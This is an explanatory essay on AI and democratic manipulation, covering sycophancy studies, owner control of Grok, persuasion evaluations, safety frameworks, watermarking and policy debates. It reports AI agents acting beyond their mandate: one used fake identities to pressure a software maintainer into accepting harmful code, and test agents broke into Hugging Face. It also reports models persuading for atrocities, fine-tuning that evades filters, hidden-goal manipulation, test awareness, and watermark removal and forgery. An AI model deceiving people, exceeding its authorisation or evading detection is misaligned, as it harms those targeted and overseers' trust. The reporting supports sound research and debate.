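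An AI that flatters its users may also give neighbours different accounts of the same budget. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas. The models' answers shifted when a user stated an opinion, and also when the researchers supplied only a label for the user's political group. A model susceptible to one cue was not necessarily susceptible to the other. Factual answers can shift too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

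The main evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments, charity and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82% had expected chatbots to push people apart. A more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it still didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

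These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a franker one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot at all. Flattering advice can be worse than frank advice and still better than none, because it may mention facts that the user had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and the shifts came from chatbots made explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's own study liked the extra-sycophantic version less, so flattery may make a chatbot more appealing only up to a point.

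A mildly flattering adviser is therefore probably a modest danger to most residents, and may even be better than no advice. The serious concern is harm to the vulnerable minority, which averages like these can easily hide. These experiments also don't show what years of flattery would do.

### The maintainer who refused

An adviser might also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. For example, it might have acquired a preference for large construction projects and slant its answers to get the flood wall built. There is no known case of this in a real vote. Better alignment would remove this risk by definition, but achieving it and verifying it are separate problems.

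In the closest real event so far, the AI's means were unwanted but its aim was not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the event in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that testers ran 122 times using AI agents. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project, using false identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

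Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it was trying to complete the exercise AISI had set. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, and mistakes in the set-up sometimes made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI can't yet say whether the agent's behaviour depended on treating the situation as fictional. So the incident is weak evidence for Harari's claim that AI systems can acquire a will to survive, but better evidence that an agent can resort to counterfeit people during an ordinary task without being told to.

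A resident might ask her AI agent to do what it can to save the city's pool, and the agent might write to councillors as 40 swimmers who don't exist. She didn't intend this, so better alignment would prevent it. Until then, the council depends on a clerk to check whether the swimmers are real. AISI says that in several cases human vigilance alone prevented a worse outcome, and only narrowly.

### Who decides Grok's politics?

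Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how an AI's owner can influence what it tells people. One way is to change the system prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each conversation. A company can rewrite the prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and the change can apply to every user.

When a user asked Grok in 2025 for the greatest threat to Western civilization, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would fix this by morning. According to WUSF (2025), Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, in line with his views. Fortune (2025) reported that in July xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness within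 days, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces a line that xAI added to Grok's instructions on 12 July, which says that Grok's answers must not come from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

xAI presumably didn't want a chatbot that praised Hitler. Better alignment would have spared the company that embarrassment, but it would also have given Musk more precise control over Grok's politics.

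His control seems to have been fairly crude. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts xAI had used, and concluded that the company had pushed Grok's answers to the right (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method). But heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* notes that the answers became more conservative on economic and civic issues and more left-wing on social ones.

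Outsiders also can't easily tell what an owner intended. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about abortion changed considerably between Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. The change could have been deliberate or a side effect of other training. Nobody can repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available. In the same audit, Grok was the only system whose answers on gun control shifted with the identity a user had revealed while discussing abortion, so an adviser can be subject to its owner's politics and still adapt to its user's.

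Newspaper readers usually have some idea of the owner's opinions, and most people who use Grok probably know who Musk is. An owner's influence is harder to see when it reaches people second-hand. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia had about 885,000 articles when it launched in October 2025, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by the following March. Wikipedia neutrally reports that Ohio's governor signed a bill restricting abortion, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". One phrase is weak evidence of bias, but Wikipedia's articles tend to become less biased as more people revise them, and Grokipedia has not reviewed users' edits since about April 2026.

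Companies may have more ordinary interests to protect as well. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about their own creators.

### One honest adviser for everyone

Finally, suppose no one in the city is trying to influence the vote. The residents' advisers have different brand names, but all run on the same model, and its answers are all true. The answers happen to describe the flood wall by what it will cost each household and the pool by how many children learn to swim there. They could equally have started with the number of homes at risk of flooding.

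Suppose 40,000 residents ask an AI adviser whether to vote for the pool or the wall, and a model's slant changes the votes of 2% of its users. With ten models of 4,000 users each, every model shifts 80 votes. If six models lean towards the pool and four towards the wall, most of these shifts cancel out, leaving a net shift of 160 votes towards the pool. If everyone uses the same model, 800 votes shift in the same direction, even though no resident has received worse advice.

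Having several companies build models may not solve the problem, because the models can share a slant. Fu and colleagues note that audits have often found a left-liberal tilt in language models, though the results vary with the topic and the wording of the questions.

There is less evidence that sharing a model narrows the range of people's opinions. Some of the best comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that people who had started out on opposite sides made more similar choices after talking to a chatbot. Part of this was probably learning, because people also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. But their choices converged about as much on questions of personal preference. If residents came to agree more on a question like the pool, it would be hard to tell from their votes whether they had learned the same facts or absorbed one model's way of weighing them.

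Making chatbots less sycophantic could make this worse. The extra-sycophantic chatbot made people's choices converge less than the ordinary one did, presumably because it agreed more with what each person already thought. A candid adviser would be better for each resident, but if they all used it, its slant might affect the vote more.

If a model's makers intend it to be even-handed, a slant is a form of misalignment that they can try to reduce. But some framing is unavoidable, as it is when a doctor describes an operation, and people will disagree about what is fair. The remaining slant is less harmful if people also get information from other models, newspapers and each other.

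### Could aligned advisers protect the city?

Democratic institutions can tolerate some misalignment. A measurably sycophantic chatbot still improved people's accuracy, and a careful human stopped a deceptive agent. Many people would conclude that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for AI to be safe for democracy, but calling it necessary is a little too strong. Institutions would probably tolerate much less misalignment from agents that acted on their own and in large numbers, because no clerk can investigate thousands of made-up people a day.

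The best objection to the claim that alignment isn't enough is that aligned advisers would help people protect their institutions. An adviser could read the whole budget for a resident, discover that the engineers' verdict on the wall was invented, and name the campaign's funders. It could also warn her about its own slant and suggest a second opinion. Most residents presumably want a council that works, so an adviser that served their considered wishes would help them keep one. The experiments in which AI argued people out of conspiracy theories suggest that such help is plausible.

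The objection depends on the advisers serving the residents rather than the companies that own the advisers. Engineers can build advisers that serve the residents, but they can't make the companies choose such advisers.

Giving each resident excellent advice could also weaken the institutions they share. Suppose 200 people used to attend the budget hearing because it was the easiest way to get their questions answered. If AI advisers now answer those questions at home, perhaps 20 will go. Everyone else saves an evening, but the councillors no longer face a full room, and fewer residents hear why their neighbours are afraid of floods. An adviser could encourage its user to attend. If she declines, it can drop the subject, which leaves the hearing nearly empty, or keep pressing her for the good of the city, which starts to look like the nagging that some philosophers count as manipulation.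 The argument that states could gradually stop needing their citizens also doesn't require any AI system to disobey.

An adviser can also only advise, so if it finds evidence that someone rigged the vote, a court, an auditor or a newspaper must be able to act on it. Aligned advisers would therefore help most in cities where those institutions are already independent, and much less where the mayor controls them.

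## What can technical safety work do about manipulation?

Technical safety work can make a company's own AI systems less likely to manipulate people and measure how much influence those systems have. It does far less about someone who downloads an open model and changes it. This limit is serious because researchers made a small open model about as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o just by having a second model pick its replies.

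### Willing or able?

A model's willingness to argue for something terrible is separate from its ability to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested willingness in *It's the Thought that Counts*. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, has six groups of 100 statements. The groups cover harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers wrong, such as torture and mass murder.

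The researchers told each model to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o played the user, who firmly disagreed at the start. It also judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Failed attempts counted too, because the same message might work on someone more vulnerable.

All ten models argued for the harmless statements, and most also argued for conspiracy theories and controversial views. They differed much more on the worst acts. OpenAI's o3 and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B almost always refused, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade about 30% of the time, and GPT-4o tried for 59 of the 100 statements. Yet when the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same 100 acts, it refused every time. Its training had apparently covered requests for help with such acts better than requests to persuade someone else to commit them.

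Companies can narrow that gap. FAR.AI's follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini models got worse. But customers can undo the training. Kowal and colleagues used a service that OpenAI sells to fine-tune GPT-4o, training it a little further on examples they had designed to evade OpenAI's filters.

| What the statement urged | GPT-4o's attempts to persuade | Attempts after fine-tuning |
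|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 100% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 100% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 93% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 99% |
| Torture | 91% | 100% |

OpenAI can at least improve its filters or close an account, but neither measure works against someone who runs Llama 3.1 8B at home. Llama was one of the most cautious models in this test, but Hackenburg and colleagues made this same small model as persuasive as GPT-4o. Its good score applies to the model as Meta released it, and is little evidence of how it will behave after someone has modified it.

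The test also measures obedience more than any tendency to manipulate unprompted, because the researchers told the models to persuade. An attempt to persuade isn't necessarily manipulation. For example, a model should probably comply when a student asks for the best case for a wealth tax.

### Two funds and a made-up supplement

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, measured both how readily a model uses manipulative tactics and how well they work. Its nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants considered a public policy, others divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and others chose between two dietary supplements.

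A third of the participants in each study read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one answer. For half of them, the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. Afterwards, participants could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up some of their bonus.

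| Subject | Gemini compared with the cards | Did telling it to manipulate help? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More effect on opinions and petitions, no clear effect on donations | No clear difference |
| Finance | More effect on how people divided the money and on whether they invested their bonus | Only in strengthening a preference people already had |
| Health | Mixed, and sometimes less effective than the cards | Yes, in reversing people's preferences |

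The researchers also used a language model to detect eight manipulative tactics in the public policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and turning people against a group. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't. So a model with a hidden goal sometimes manipulates without being told to. But using these tactics more than three times as often made no clear difference to what people thought about the policies.

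This fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade mostly by supplying many claims. It also poses a slight problem for technical safety, because a company could train a model not to use guilt trips or false urgency and still leave most of its influence in place. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion, though this may be partly because Gemini used them more on people who were already resisting.

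A chatbot that calmly made up 20 statistics could do well on this measure of willingness, because inventing facts isn't one of the eight tactics. The measure of success, like the persuasive effect in other experiments, includes both fair and unfair influence, so Akbulut and colleagues call it persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy. The cards used for comparison were one-sided too, so the comparison shows only how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

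Results from one country may not hold elsewhere. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests only on Americans could miss these differences.

### Ten minutes or four months

FAR.AI's test takes about ten minutes to run on a commercial model. Google published some results from its human studies with the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the full study came out four months later, with details on all three countries. Companies release new models so often that many users can have stopped using a model by the time a thorough human study of it is published.

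Ethics also limits what researchers can test on people. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, the supplements and the charities so that nobody would come to real harm, then explained this to participants and quizzed them on it. Researchers could not ethically test FAR.AI's harmful statements on real people to see how many would agree to join a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues note that even a secret persuasion experiment on a Reddit debating forum, which avoided such topics, drew serious ethical objections.

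Simulated people avoid these problems but may behave differently from real ones. Gemini used more manipulative tactics with simulated participants than with humans. In the FAR.AI test, GPT-4o's rate of attempts on the worst topics rose from 64% to 71% when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user instead of GPT-4o, which is too small a change to alter the main finding. Simulated users are much less useful for measuring whether manipulation succeeds, because a language model saying it has changed its mind doesn't show that a voter would.

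Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of AI companies' safety documents, notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newest model recognises tests much more often than before, and that the effect on the results is unclear. If a model manipulates less when it recognises a test, tests on simulated and real people could both make it look safer than it is.

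### Google's threshold and OpenAI's missing category

Some companies have written frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, and told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants to track this risk. The April 2026 edition, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that this was still the newest edition in late September.

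Once a model reaches the threshold, Google has to decide whether safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and account bans reduce the risk enough for release. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The 2026 edition recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights than before, but not the strongest, because Google argues that this kind of harm develops relatively slowly and that society has ways to defend itself. That reasoning is sensible up to a point, but extra time helps only if people notice the harm, and small shifts in public opinion are very hard to detect.

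Google calls the threshold exploratory and does not define it with a number, such as a certain shift on an opinion scale. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement with little outside accountability, though Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on independent testing for manipulation.

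Google may also consider other companies' models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for one company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the safety standard for all of them.

By contrast, OpenAI originally tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) leaves persuasion out of its three tracked categories. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions.

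By that definition, an AI system that swung a national election without anyone dying might not count as causing severe harm. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on the use of its products for campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations exposed the fake Russian institute, but they cover only OpenAI's products and start after the model is in use.

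Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a category for research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that the company might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's November account of its safety process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes sandboxes, monitoring and alignment checks, which are mainly ways to control what the model itself does.

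Anthropic also left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but said the capability was not yet well enough understood. xAI does test for persuasion, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation.

These frameworks bind only the companies that adopt them. Google warns in its framework that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove its safeguards, but the company can still release the weights if it decides that the benefits outweigh the risks. After the release, the threshold can no longer restrict that model.

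### Teaching a model not to lie

*Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, is an early and influential case for holding AI systems to a standard of truth. It distinguishes honest systems, which say what they believe, from truthful ones, which avoid saying false things. Evans and his co-authors prefer to judge truthfulness because an outsider can check a statement against the evidence without working out what a machine believes, or whether it believes anything.

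No system can avoid every mistake, so "Truthful AI" proposes that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that a system of its time should have recognised as likely to be wrong. A chatbot that makes up an engineers' report on a flood wall would clearly break this rule, but one that lists every real drawback of the wall and none of its benefits would not. The rule would therefore help a lot with the inaccurate claims in the persuasion experiments, but much less with the selective use of true ones. The paper also recognises that whoever enforces such a standard could use it for censorship.

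Companies now publish principles that go beyond truthfulness. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and helping people make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the models not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. Like the account of manipulation as hidden influence, this test misses open nagging, though the rule against bypassing reasoning may cover some of it.

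Developers have to train a model to follow a written principle. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts a reply, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten replies. A model then compares pairs of new replies and picks the better fit with the principles from each pair, and developers use these choices to train a reward model. If the model making the choices can't recognise a subtle manipulation, the training may reward it.

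OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow its new Model Spec. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Persuasion raises many difficult cases. For instance, a user may ask for help with a speech meant to make people angry about a real injustice, and anger might be an appropriate response.

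This kind of training can protect the millions of people who use a company's chatbot as intended, but someone with an open model can fine-tune it on different principles or none at all.

### Does it treat both sides alike?

Companies also try to measure political slant. Anthropic published a test in November 2025 that uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might be for an essay defending a Democratic policy, and its partner for an essay defending the Republican one. A Claude model then judges whether the two replies are equally thorough and helpful. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

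Grok 4's score and the New York Times finding that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right could both be correct, although they seem to conflict. A model may write two equally good essays on request and still lean one way when asked a plain question, such as which party is responsible for more violence. The tests also covered different questions, and Grok's instructions changed several times that year.

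OpenAI's own test, from October 2025, is closer to ordinary use. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, some in loaded language, and checks the replies for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or inflaming the user's. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so it is a poor guide to how often a voter who asks about a candidate gets a biased reply.

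In both tests, the company chose the questions and one of its own language models graded the answers. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge instead, and found that people in both parties saw a left-wing slant in many models' answers. This method doesn't rely on a company to evaluate its own models, but people may perceive a slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

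Older tests gave models a political questionnaire with fixed options. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that models answered differently when they could reply freely, as they would in a real conversation.

Equal treatment isn't always the right goal. If one user asks for proof that a past election was stolen and another asks for proof that it was fair, giving both the same accurate answer would be better than writing two equally confident essays. Someone has to decide which questions are unsettled, and people disagree about that. Tests for equal treatment are still useful for noticing when an update has shifted a model sharply. Testers can also run them on an open model, but the results apply only to the version they have.

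### Green words and red words

Another approach is to mark AI-written text so that software can recognise it later. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a well-known method in 2023, which works roughly like this:

1. Before the model chooses each word, the software feeds the previous word and a secret key into a formula, which divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words. Suppose each group has half the words.
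2. The software slightly raises the chance of choosing a green word. If only one word makes sense, the model will still choose it.
3. The next word produces a new division, so a reader sees no fixed list of favourite words.
4. To check a text, someone with the key works out which words were green and counts them.

(Models actually work with tokens, which may be parts of words, but the principle is the same.)

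Human writing should be about half green, because the writer doesn't know the key. If a text has *T* words and *G* of them are green, the test measures how far *G* is above half, in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

Suppose a 200-word text has 150 green words. Then z is 50 divided by about 7.1, or roughly 7. A person would use that many green words by chance in fewer than one in a trillion such texts, so the evidence that a machine wrote it is overwhelming.

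Suppose someone then asks another model to paraphrase the text, and only a fifth of the word pairs survive. Those 40 pairs are still 75% green, but the other 160 are only about half green. The total falls to about 110 green pairs, and z falls to 1.4. About 8% of human texts would score at least that high, so a teacher or an election official couldn't fairly accuse anyone on this evidence. A very long text might still be detectable, since even a weak pattern becomes clear over thousands of words.

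Even without paraphrasing, marked political comments are hard to identify because they are usually short. A marked comment of 50 words would have about 38 green words, but so would about one in 6,500 human comments. The FCC received around 4 million genuine comments on net neutrality, so a rule that flagged every comment with at least 38 green words would have wrongly flagged about 600. It would also have missed many marked comments that fell just below 38.

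Google uses a related watermarking method, SynthID, in Gemini. Its researchers reported in Nature in 2024 that users rated marked and unmarked replies about equally in a trial of about 20 million replies, so a watermark need not make a chatbot worse. A watermark can help a company recognise its own chatbot's output, or catch a careless operator who copies and pastes it.

A careful propaganda operator will choose an open model, because the watermarking software usually sits outside the model's weights and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can delete it. Developers can try to train the watermark into the weights, but further training can weaken it. The absence of a watermark therefore doesn't show that a human wrote the text. If the public came to think it did, unmarked propaganda would become more believable.

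Attackers can also forge watermarks to make a person's own writing look AI-generated. In 2024 Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed that an attacker could learn to imitate several watermarks by querying the marked model, for less than $50. A campaign could then add the pattern to a statement that an opponent really wrote. Like proof of personhood, a watermark doesn't show whether a text is misleading, since plenty of honest citizens use AI to tidy up their letters.

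### An AI that only predicts

Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed a more fundamental change. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his co-authors argue that companies should stop racing to build agents that pursue goals in the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without trying to bring about any particular outcome. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero that year to develop it.

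A Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories that might explain the available data and gives each a probability. The other uses those theories to answer questions, taking their uncertainty into account. If ten websites say that a council has hidden money, a Scientist AI would take as given only that the websites say so. It would weigh possible explanations, including that the story is true and that one person runs all ten sites, and might answer that there is a 4% chance the hidden money exists. Because it would not be trained on people's approval, as some chatbots are, it would have no reason to flatter them.

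The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent sends a message, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the message will cause serious harm, and block it if the probability is too high. To block manipulation this way, someone would first have to define the harm precisely enough to predict it, and philosophers have not produced such a definition for manipulation in general.

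Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI with the abilities of today's best models. Considering every theory that fits the data would take an impossible amount of computation, so the system would have to approximate, and its approximations could be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Companies also want agents because customers pay for systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

A predictor without goals can still be the most useful part of a system for manipulating people. The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was such a predictor, and a more accurate one would make the manipulation more effective. Bengio and his co-authors recognise that people could turn a Scientist AI into an agent or misuse its answers, so access to it would need controls, which would be much harder to maintain if the weights leaked.

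The guardrail might still help against open models if it worked for the person receiving the message. A platform can check what a propagandist posts even though it can't make him run a safety check, and a voter can ask her own assistant whether a stranger's claims are true. Neither needs access to the model that wrote the message. But the assistant would have to be accurate enough to be useful, and the voter would have to suspect something, which she may not do after three months of happily chatting with a supposed friend.

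## Do concern for institutions and technical safety compete or depend on each other?

Concern for institutions and technical safety compete to some extent, because a government or foundation can't spend the same money on both, and the two sometimes justify opposite policies. But they mostly depend on each other. Companies can drop safety measures that no law requires, and a regulator that can't test AI systems has to rely on what companies say about them. Experiments have also found no consistent evidence that talk of AI wiping out humanity makes people less worried about more immediate harms.

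### An engineering question or a political one?

One complaint about technical safety is that it treats a political question as an engineering one. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who used to run the White House science office, argued that the field's technical agenda could not answer critical questions about advanced AI. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and organisations around it.

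Suppose a city uses AI to decide which tenants get urgent repairs. Engineers can test whether the system follows the city's rules. But a perfect score wouldn't show that the rules are fair, that a tenant can appeal, or that the city should have bought the system.

Lazar and Nelson also pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. That is fairly direct competition, although the companies made both choices and safety researchers may not have wanted the cuts.

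The complaint about narrowness has probably become less true since 2023. That November, Lazar helped organise Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), which brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability. The new £100 million British taskforce that Lazar and Nelson had mentioned later became the AI Security Institute. Its researchers worked on the experiments in which AI was more persuasive than debaters and canvassers, so a body set up for AI safety has produced some of the best evidence on political persuasion.

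### Eight billion people, or ten trillion

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a broader criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountability in automated decisions. They accept that AI poses long-term risks, but argue that people who treat superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) as inevitable end up asking how to align it, when citizens should first decide what kinds of AI they want.

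They also object to a calculation associated with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today. Suppose a project lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the project saves 8,000 lives on average. If we also count 10 trillion people who might live later, it saves about 10 million, which makes almost any project to protect courts or elections look trivial. But nobody can measure probabilities this small, and if the true reduction is one in a billion, the 10 million falls to 10,000.

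This is a good objection to that calculation, but the case for technical safety doesn't need the calculation. In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2018, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If that outcome were extinction, the expected number of deaths would be 5% of 8 billion people, or 400 million, without counting anyone unborn. The dispute is then about whether the 5% means anything, because, as Loi and colleagues point out, such numbers are personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the odds of a coin toss.

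They also report that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and they argue that such spending can leave nearer-term problems neglected, including emotional manipulation by AI.

One of their arguments gives the two sides a reason to cooperate. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that weaker democracies would coordinate less well, and that humanity might then fail to deal with existential threats. They acknowledge that their claim about bias against such complicated risks needs empirical research. But if this sequence of events is plausible, even someone who cares only about preventing extinction has a reason to protect democratic institutions.

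### If nobody can control the system

Safety researchers reply that institutional reform is useless if people can't control the systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report the worry that working only on present harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. For example, a court order to switch off a dangerous system achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out.

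This is right if such systems are coming, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that they are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question.

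They argue that companies will let AI systems make important decisions only after the systems have behaved well in less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that researchers can work on, partly by examining the system's internals.

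Events in 2026 have made this less reassuring. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. The incident partly fits the argument, because the failure happened in a test and OpenAI responded to it. But the test harmed an outside company, and OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

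*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects wouldn't make AI just like earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since a technology can spread slowly at first and still become something older rules can't handle.

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people. All five agree that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. They also agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control over government decisions, and that independent auditors should examine the most advanced systems. For the systems that exist now, both sides want much the same things from governments. They disagree about much stronger AI. The three *AI 2027* writers expect other methods of control to fail as systems become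 increasingly superhuman, so they think alignment becomes essential.

### Where the policies conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. The policies they propose include protecting the free press, supporting research on AI risks, giving whistleblowers legal protection and requiring companies to report failures. Narayanan and Kapoor think people on both sides can support these policies, because they would help whether or not superintelligence arrives.

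The two concerns conflict over who should have powerful AI. If the main danger is a superintelligent system, it makes sense to let only a few closely watched organisations build one. But that policy could make things worse if the main danger is people using AI to gain power over others, because only a few organisations would control the technology.

Manipulation is a small example of this problem. A ban on releasing open models would make it harder for a propagandist to get a chatbot without safeguards. But it would also leave more voters dependent on a few companies' models, so a slant in any one of them would reach more people.

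Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour openness, and say policymakers should be ready to change course. They also think limits would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimate that open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A few months could still be useful for repairing software or warning election officials, as Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge.

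The 2026 essay also acknowledges a weakness in its strategy. Resilience requires legislatures to fund it and many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly. As of May 2026, the essay had found no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides support. Its alternative to strict control of AI therefore relies heavily on the institutions that other writers fear AI will weaken.

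### Five frightening headlines

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in Nature that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans.

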